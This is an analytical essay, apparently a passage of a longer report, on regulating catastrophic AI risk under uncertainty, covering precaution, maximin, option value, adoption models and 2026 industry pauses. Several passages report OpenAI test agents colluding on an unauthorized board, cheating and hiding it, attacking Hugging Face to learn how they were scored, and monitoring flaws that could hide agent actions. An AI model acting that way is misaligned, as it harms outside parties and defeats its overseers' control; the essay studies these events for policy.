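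The procedure is most useful for large events that have at least some precedent. Underwriters have experience of power cuts, chemical accidents and cyberattacks, and could estimate what an AI-assisted version would cost. The American state laws set their threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and there have been many disasters of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much weaker against these laws than against a measure that depends on the probability of extinction. A scenario also shows at which step someone could have prevented the harm, unlike a single percentage for extinction.

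### What the 2026 incidents are evidence for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. An independent investigation by METR, published in August 2026, reported that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

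An essay in the Breakthrough Journal by self-described long-standing supporters of technological progress finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. It argues that training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned both to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to reveal how it might fail. It adds that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

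Safety researchers would accept much of this account, because it describes the mechanism they have been warning about. Well before the incident, Bengio argued that an AI system is safe as long as it can easily achieve its goal within its restrictions. When it can't, it is likely to look for loopholes, much as a company's lawyers do. He also expected some systems to tamper with the process that scores them. The agents in the incident fit this description well, since they faced impossible tasks and attacked another company to learn about the scoring. They could do this without being conscious or hating anyone, so the incident isn't reassuring even if they had only learned bad habits.

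Safety researchers expect the same behaviour from more capable systems to do far more damage, while the Breakthrough Journal argues that commentators have extended the results of extreme tests far beyond the conditions in which they were observed. Comparing the test to a test flight supports some caution about the result, but test flights take place in controlled airspace, and this test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. The test ran without the model's usual safeguards, which is a reason not to expect the same behaviour from a commercial chatbot. But developers will keep running such tests, because they have to know what their models can do, and the tests themselves can do harm.

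The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both for a model that follows an instruction to make a weapon and for one that breaks a rule against hacking. The word is often vague, but a law can avoid the problem by treating these as different dangers, as California's SB 53 does.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that nobody had observed any of the steps that lead to extinction in the usual argument: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in autonomous systems, and misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct. He also saw current models' habit of flattering users as a sign that they defer to people too much. The attack in which hundreds of agents broke their instructions and secretly worked together is hard to reconcile with such deference, and it weakens his claim about strategic awareness. But the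 attack killed nobody and OpenAI was able to contain the agents, so nobody has yet observed lethal and uncorrectable misalignment.

The more surprising the incident would have been if AI posed no danger of extinction, the more it should raise an estimate of that risk. If two people think it was three times as likely in a world where people eventually lose control of AI as in one where they don't, the one who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and the one who started at 0.1% to about 0.3%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of ten. A sceptic who thinks badly designed tests would produce such behaviour in either world should hardly change his estimate. The incident is therefore unlikely to bring the two sides to agree on the risk of extinction.

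The July 2026 incident is much stronger evidence about smaller catastrophes and about how companies behave. It showed that agents can evade a leading developer's control and cooperate to attack outsiders, and that the developer's precautions may fail to stop them. The state laws apply only to foreseeable risks, and after this incident a developer can hardly claim that an attack by its agents was unforeseeable. Whether such an attack could do enough harm to reach the laws' threshold is still a matter of judgment, but hospitals, insurers and network operators have enough experience with human hackers to make an informed judgment.

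## Acting without reliable probabilities

A legislature that distrusts every estimate of the probability of catastrophe still has to decide what to do. If it passes no law, companies will keep building more capable systems, which also has consequences. Several arguments are meant to guide the choice without a reliable probability. Some are based only on the worst possible outcome, and others on the advantage of waiting before taking an irreversible step.

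Economists call uncertainty deep or Knightian when people can list the possible outcomes but have no good basis for saying how likely each one is. The name "Knightian" comes from Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty from risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number.

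Milton Friedman and other economists denied that such uncertainty exists, because everyone's choices imply some probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers also imply probabilities, but those probabilities need not be well founded. He concedes that complete uncertainty is rare. Officials can usually at least say that a probability lies between two limits.

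### A range instead of a number

Regulators can sometimes justify a rule knowing only the range of its possible benefits. Sunstein illustrates this approach, called break-even analysis, with a hypothetical cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt the rule even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

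The same method can settle some questions about AI. A rule that costs 1% of GDP for ten years is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.085 percentage points. Suppose officials agree only that the risk over the decade is between 1% and 5%, and that the rule would remove a tenth of it. The rule would then lower the risk by 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is enough to justify it. If the range is instead 0.01% to 5%, the reduction could be as small as 0.001 points, and officials can't use the method to decide whether to adopt the rule. A cheap reporting law could still be justified, because even a tiny reduction in risk would cover its cost.

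If one treats all possibilities as equally likely because reliable probabilities are missing, the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" get 50% each, but splitting the first into "catastrophe through misuse" and "catastrophe through loss of control" raises the total chance of catastrophe to 67%. Sunstein calls the method essentially arbitrary.

### Weak and strong precaution

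The precautionary principle has more than twenty versions. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars governments from postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental harm merely because the science is uncertain. Lawyers call this a weak version because it rules out uncertainty as an excuse for governments to do nothing but does not specify what they should do. Supporters of ordinary cost-benefit analysis can accept it, since that analysis never required certainty.

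But the phrase "cost-effective" is ambiguous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) takes it to mean that a government should choose the cheapest way of reaching its goal. On that reading, a government that wanted almost complete protection against AI could spend enormous sums, as long as no cheaper method existed. Others take it to mean that the benefits must exceed the costs. That sets a sensible limit on spending, but it requires officials to know roughly how likely the harm is.

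Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Statement, signed by 32 scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. Druzin and colleagues think this makes sense for AI because developers know more about their products than anyone else. They argue that states should not allow AI products onto the market until the developers fully understand the possible harm, including any threat to human survival.

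The point about who holds the information is a good reason to make developers test their models and report the results. But no developer could meet the full standard of complete understanding, because people can use a general-purpose model for an unlimited range of tasks and no set of tests covers them all. A law that required it would therefore amount to a ban on general-purpose AI, although its text might describe a licensing system.

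### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is a more precise rule for decisions under deep uncertainty. Under this rule, we choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, gives an example in which option A will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B seems the obvious choice.

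Maximin can also lead to absurd decisions, such as never crossing a street. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only in special circumstances:

1. We cannot assign reliable probabilities.
2. We care very little about what we could gain beyond the result that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that we can hardly accept.

Gardiner turned these conditions into a restricted precautionary principle, under which a government should act to avoid the worst case when all three are met and the threat is realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates. Elster had argued in 1983 for applying maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein observes that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. That is a reason for caution about placing AI in this category, since thoughtful people have misjudged which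 technologies belong there.

A small example shows how maximin differs from expected value. Suppose regulating AI always leads to a loss of 5 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe. Doing nothing leads to a loss of 1,000 units if a catastrophe occurs and no loss otherwise. If the probability of a catastrophe without regulation is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so expected value favours regulation if *p* is above 0.5%. The worst possible loss is 5 with regulation and 1,000 without it, so maximin favours regulation at any probability above zero, even one in a trillion.

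Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He argues that if a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, adopting a rule that reduces this risk is better than waiting until people can measure the costs and benefits. He therefore supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of frontier models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

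But maximin does not support rules that reduce a risk without eliminating it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and regulation that costs 5 units lowers its probability from 2% to 1%. The regulation prevents an expected loss of 10 units, so it is worthwhile by expected value. The worst outcome, however, is a loss of 1,005 units with regulation and 1,000 without it, so maximin, strictly applied, favours doing nothing. It would also rule out audits, incident reports and SB 1047, because none of these makes a catastrophe impossible.

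A modified rule avoids this result by assuming the worst credible probability instead of the worst outcome. Officials agree on a range of probabilities and choose the policy with the lowest expected cost at the most pessimistic end. If the highest credible probability is 5%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50, while a law that costs 5 and halves the risk has an expected cost of 5 + 25 = 30. In this example the law is better whenever the top of the range is above 1%. This rule fits Tokson's conclusion much better than maximin does, but people must agree on how pessimistic a reasonable estimate can be. He relies on a survey of AI experts, and anyone who rejects such surveys will reject his upper limit too.

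### Catastrophes on both sides

Unregulated AI might also prevent a catastrophe, which the example has so far ignored. An AI system might, for instance, design a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic that would otherwise cause a loss of 1,000 units. If regulation would delay the system too long for that, the example needs a third possibility.

| | No catastrophe | AI causes a catastrophe | AI could prevent a catastrophe | Worst outcome |
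|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 5 | 5 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Maximin now favours doing nothing, but only by 5 units. If the loss from the pandemic were 990 instead of 1,000, the worst outcome with regulation would be 995, and maximin would favour regulation again. The decision depends on which of two imagined disasters is slightly larger, however likely each is. Expected value gives a more sensible answer. It favours regulation if the chance that AI causes a catastrophe exceeds the chance that it prevents one by more than 0.5 percentage points, but someone who turned to maximin because they lacked probabilities can't apply that test.

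In *Laws of Fear* (2005), which Druzin and colleagues quote, Sunstein made the general objection that the precautionary principle threatens to be paralyzing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". If a government must avoid every option that could end in disaster, it may have no options left.

Gardiner answers that only realistic threats count. This excludes fantasies on both sides, such as an AI system that destroys the world because a regulator annoyed it. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability. The restriction can still work, since we often know that something is extremely unlikely without knowing whether a more plausible threat has a probability of 1% or 10%. But it doesn't resolve the example, because many experts think AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and many think it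 could help stop one.

A more successful reply is to choose measures that sacrifice little. An incident-reporting duty would hardly delay a vaccine, so its figure in the third column would be close to 5 instead of 1,005. Gardiner relied on a similar point about climate change when he called the costs of stabilizing emissions manageable. Sunstein disagrees, because he thinks eliminating the worst climate scenarios would require spending a great deal at once, raise energy prices sharply and probably increase poverty. He thinks eliminating the worst AI scenarios would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing hardly needs a special principle to justify it.

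His own proposal keeps the worst case in view but compares it with what a precaution would sacrifice. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody can say which is more likely. Maximin favours the ban, but a society that can easily bear a loss of $10 million should allow the technology. If the possible loss were millions of deaths and the possible gain slightly cheaper goods, it should choose the ban. According to Sunstein, maximin makes most sense under three conditions:

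- the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other;
- the possible gains from the options do not differ hugely;
- choosing the safer option does not lead to extremely large losses.

AI rules differ in how well they meet these conditions. A rule against expert-level help with biological weapons meets them well, because it would prevent a very bad outcome and most users would lose nothing. A long pause in AI development meets the first condition but probably fails the other two, since it could deprive patients of cures and reduce growth. Someone who expects few benefits from advanced AI would judge the pause more favourably.

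Sunstein also points out that governments face many dangers at once. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for a very bad but not catastrophic event with a 90% chance of happening. He accepts that no rule settles the hardest cases. If a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if they later prove excessive.

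### Waiting before an irreversible step

Some precautions make sense even for people who care only about expected value. When a step is irreversible and we will soon know more about its effects, waiting lets us avoid it if those effects turn out to be harmful.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. There is a 95% chance that publication will do 10 units of good and a 5% chance that criminals will use the model to do 100 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal which case is true, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9. Testing first and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Economists call the gain of 4.05 option value.

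This gain depends on the release being irreversible and on researchers learning from the delay. If the company instead kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after only 5 units of harm, releasing it at once would be worth 9.25, more than waiting. If a year of testing would reveal nothing, waiting would reduce the value of publication from 4.5 to 3.55. Option value therefore supports limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models much more strongly than limits on services that a company can switch off. It supports a pause only if researchers use the time to learn something.

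*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. In its model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage in each sector that uses it is proportional to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors cannot switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none is coming. If they start out believing there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

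Suppose the new technology suits all sectors equally well. A sector should adopt it once

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *a*) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *b*)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains the loss to a stuck sector, which can no longer produce *O* and suffers damage equal to δ times its new output. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are *a* and *b*, and ρ is the discount rate.

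Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half of all sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Solving their condition with the same numbers gives the following dates.

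| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sector should adopt | Half of all sectors | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

A technology that improves faster should start sooner but take longer to spread. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt it earlier, because its advantage over the old technology grows faster. In more dangerous sectors, two reasons to wait outweigh that advantage. Faster improvement also means a later disaster would do more damage, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the distant future. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

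Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Automated disinformation, for example, could be very harmful to democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore would correct both problems, but regulators would need detailed knowledge to set it. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bar the most dangerous ones until a certain date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, provided that companies in every sector ignore some of the damage.

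The model explains why a society that expects great benefits from AI might still want to introduce it slowly, but its figures are a poor guide to actual timing. The starting belief of 20% is double a median from a survey of AI experts, so the model relies on the kind of probability that is in dispute. It also concerns how quickly sectors adopt AI, whereas an AI system that escaped from a developer's laboratory could do harm before any sector had adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution and note that faster adoption could be best if other rules prevented misuse.

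Another assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes an opposing argument by the economist Joshua Gans. Some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until companies use the technology, so slowing adoption would also slow the learning. Gans accepts that this argument is weaker if a rollout is irreversible. The argument is convincing for effects on jobs, which a government can observe in a few industries first, but much less so for biological weapons, because a test can reveal the danger before release and a mistake after release could be fatal.

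### When test results should decide

If a government waits for evidence, it needs to know how much evidence is enough. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, weighs the cost of a false alarm against the cost of missing a real danger. A regulator should restrict a model if its test result is at least

(chance that the model is safe / chance that it is dangerous) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

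times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

With the earlier costs, a false alarm costs 5 and a miss costs 995 more than regulating. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and test scores average 0 for safe models and 1 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The regulator should restrict every model that scores above −0.2. This would catch 88% of the dangerous models but also restrict 58% of the safe ones. Many models would pass and many would fail, so testing and continued monitoring make sense.

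With more extreme numbers, testing becomes pointless. If a catastrophe caused a loss of a million units instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to −7.1. Almost no model could pass, so the regulator might as well stop them all immediately. If the loss were 1,000 but only one model in 100,000 was dangerous, the threshold would rise to 6.7, and she might as well allow them all. The theory thus gives three zones, in which she should stop models, wait and monitor them, or allow them.

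Better tests widen the middle zone. If dangerous models scored around 3 instead of 1, about 15% of safe models would pass even if a catastrophe did a million units of harm. The test would also catch 28% of the dangerous models in the case where she would otherwise allow everything. With a useless test, only the extreme policies remain, which may help explain why people who distrust all current safety tests often want either a ban or no rules at all. Limited trials have a similar effect because they reduce the harm that a missed danger can do. They work best for products with a known purpose, such as medical devices, since nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model.

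Under deep uncertainty, a regulator can't calculate these thresholds with any precision. She can still see that extreme policies need extreme assumptions about how harmful a catastrophe would be or how unlikely it is, and that paying for better tests is worthwhile across a wide range of views.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, they depend on it so much that change is slow and expensive. He recommended making decisions that society can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

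The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts that Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. American federal agencies face the same choice. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggests that they consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warns that delay has costs. Sunstein notes that agencies often can't calculate those costs because they lack the information they are waiting for.

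Critics of early regulation would resolve the dilemma by waiting. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, thinks governments should postpone any rule aimed at existential risk until "regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". He contrasts AI's certain benefits with a danger that people do not agree on. During the debate on SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about imagined threats. These critics are right that a rule based on guesses can miss the actual danger and be hard to repeal.

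In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that when calls for "evidence-based" policy set too high a standard of proof, governments systematically neglect some risks. They add that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels once used similar language to delay regulation. That comparison is a reason to be wary of motives, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. They think the first aim of AI rules should be to help people identify and study the risks. This proposal is persuasive because developers hold much of the relevant evidence and may have little reason to publish it. Critics who want policy to follow the evidence should therefore welcome laws that require companies to produce it.

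This agreement does not extend to costly measures. In 1991 Robert van Lierop, who represented Vanuatu in the climate negotiations, said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Someone who thinks the same about AI will not be satisfied with reporting duties. But small island states could point to a physical mechanism and measured levels of carbon dioxide, so they were asking governments to act on incomplete evidence rather than almost none. The evidence of risk from AI is much stronger for cyberattacks than for extinction. A legislature can reasonably require stronger evidence for a pause than for an audit, provided it also funds the search for that evidence.

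### Whether international law requires action

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have no choice about whether to act, because international law already obliges them to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They reason as follows:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment.
2. Experts' warnings about AI meet its threshold of serious or irreversible damage.
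3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life in human rights law gives people a way to enforce this duty.

The first step is doubtful. Many treaties on pollution, wildlife and chemicals contain precautionary language, and the General Court of the European Union has extended the precautionary principle to health and consumer safety. But a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only "a trend" in that direction. Some scholars think that in general international law the principle still applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite most of these contrary views in their notes, but they state their conclusion more confidently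 than such a divided record allows.

Their best support for a duty to act is the same 2011 opinion, in which the chamber held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take appropriate measures when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The European Court of Human Rights also relied on the principle in 2009, when it ruled against Romania for failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and to inform the public. A court could apply this reasoning to a government that ignored credible warnings about AI. But both cases concerned physical activities at known sites, and neither involved a danger whose existence experts dispute.

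Even if the duty exists, it is probably modest. The cases require states to assess risks, inform people, take appropriate measures and sometimes cooperate with other countries, but not to ban whatever they cannot prove safe. In a dispute over pulp mills in 2010, the International Court of Justice refused to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues admit that this reversal lacks sufficient international support. They also complain that existing rules do not address AI as an existential threat. California has since required large developers to assess the risk that a model evades their control, and a court might find that such a law largely meets the duty.

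They also draw on Sunstein, who accepted in *Laws of Fear* that precaution can be legitimate when people face a potential catastrophe of unknown probability. This fairly answers critics who cite him against all precautionary regulation. But his 2024 essay makes the case for precaution depend heavily on what people would lose by it, so it does not support an obligation to regulate AI regardless of those losses.

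The precautionary principle is more useful as a defence for states that choose to regulate. In 2001, in a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A government that restricted imported AI systems on safety grounds could cite that ruling if accused of obstructing trade, though it would still have to comply with other trade rules.

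Enforcing a duty to regulate would be harder. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because courts and committees can already hear complaints under it, and climate campaigners have used them. But the countries that matter most are largely beyond the reach of these bodies. China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States has ratified it but does not let individuals bring complaints to the committee that monitors it.

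## Whether regulation would lower the risk

A rule on AI does no good if it leaves the risk unchanged, whatever international law requires. The case for regulation needs evidence that developers take too little care without a rule and would take more care with one. Regulation must also avoid simply moving the danger elsewhere.

### Why developers might take too little care

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is building a model that could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, the value of a million lives at $10 million each. A precaution that costs $5 billion would lower the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That saves society an expected $10 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution saves its shareholders an expected $1 billion at most, which is less than it costs. Economists call the part of the loss that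 falls on outsiders an externality.

Liability can't fully correct this, because a court can't collect more than the company has, and no private insurer could pay out $10 trillion. The problem grows with the size of the disaster. A large developer could pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the American state laws, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a fairly good reason to prevent such an accident, at least if the victims could prove the cause. Nobody could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. The company's managers might die in it too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but their own deaths would be a tiny part of the harm, and they may stand to make a fortune by taking the risk.

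Competition can lead a company to rush a release even when it is worried about the risks. Suppose two equally matched developers can each release a new model immediately or spend three months making it safer. If both make the same choice, each earns 200 units. If only one waits, it earns 100 and its rival earns 300. Each immediate release also adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each company 1,000 units. Their expected earnings are as follows.

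| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 200, B 200 | A 80, B 280 |
| A releases at once | A 280, B 80 | A 160, B 160 |

Each company earns 80 more by releasing at once, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and earn 160, instead of the 200 they would earn if both waited. A law that made both wait would benefit both, so it isn't strange for companies to ask for limits on themselves. With these numbers, though, each company would wait voluntarily if a hasty release carried more than a 10% chance of disaster. The argument for regulation is strongest when a risk is small enough for a company to accept but too large for the public.

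Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a different kind of competition, a "Race to the Top", partly offsets this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This probably works for practices that are cheap and attractive to staff, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, which costs much more. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

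### What companies did without a law

In the second half of 2026, leading developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, but no law required them to slow down. In July, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

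On September 12, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of such research would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

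1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors on their premises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company gives evaluators quite the access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

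OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the flaws they found, and decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

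The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Companies that sign it promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

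Since October, the companies have made more promises and continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would hold back new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. That day, the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

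The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies in the accord agreed on December 3 to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the president could still resist.

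Companies did slow down without a law, which contradicts the simplest version of the competition argument. Investors did not clearly punish them either. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, by 5% in one report and by more than 10% in Denar's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, but one day's trading soon after a stock market launch is weak evidence.

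But the pauses were short. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a company could lose its position by pausing for much longer. He also wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the minimum he wants for all companies, and roughly what one would expect of a company whose rivals might not wait.

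AI companies might agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to limit output usually break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials doubt AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. These officials have in mind a 2014 federal policy statement that covers sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement on when to release a model or how fast to improve it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid this dispute, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

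### How a rule could make things worse

A rule can lower the risk from the companies it covers and still raise the total risk. Suppose regulated developers have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and less careful developers elsewhere would have a 3% chance if they did the same work. If a rule halves the risk from regulated developers and no work moves elsewhere, the total risk falls to 0.5%. If a fifth of the work moves to the less careful developers, the total returns to 1%, and if more moves, the total is higher than it was before the rule.

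Developers that slow down may be overtaken by rivals that don't. Within one country, this is more of a problem for voluntary pauses than for laws, since a law also binds the companies that would rather not wait. Internationally, it is the main objection to American regulation. President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying China might otherwise catch up. Anthropic also says that democracies must stay ahead and that their lead depends heavily on computing power.

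ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that others have already tested, and sometimes benefit from theft, so an American slowdown would leave them less to follow. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would remove a good part of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

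These estimates make release delays look safer than limits on internal research. A single 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would use up at most about half of a six-month lead. A wait after every new generation of models could use up all of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so his waiting period is easier to defend if those controls work.

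If licensing allows only three companies to offer the most capable models, most banks, hospitals and government offices will depend on them, and a single hidden flaw or stolen model could affect all these institutions at once. But three companies are easier to inspect than thirty. Whether licensing lowers the risk therefore depends partly on whether inspectors can find the flaws.

Critics also fear that the leading companies will write the rules for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A $10 million annual audit takes 2% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.02% at one that brings in $50 billion. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an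 antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The companies do take part in writing the rules. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders.

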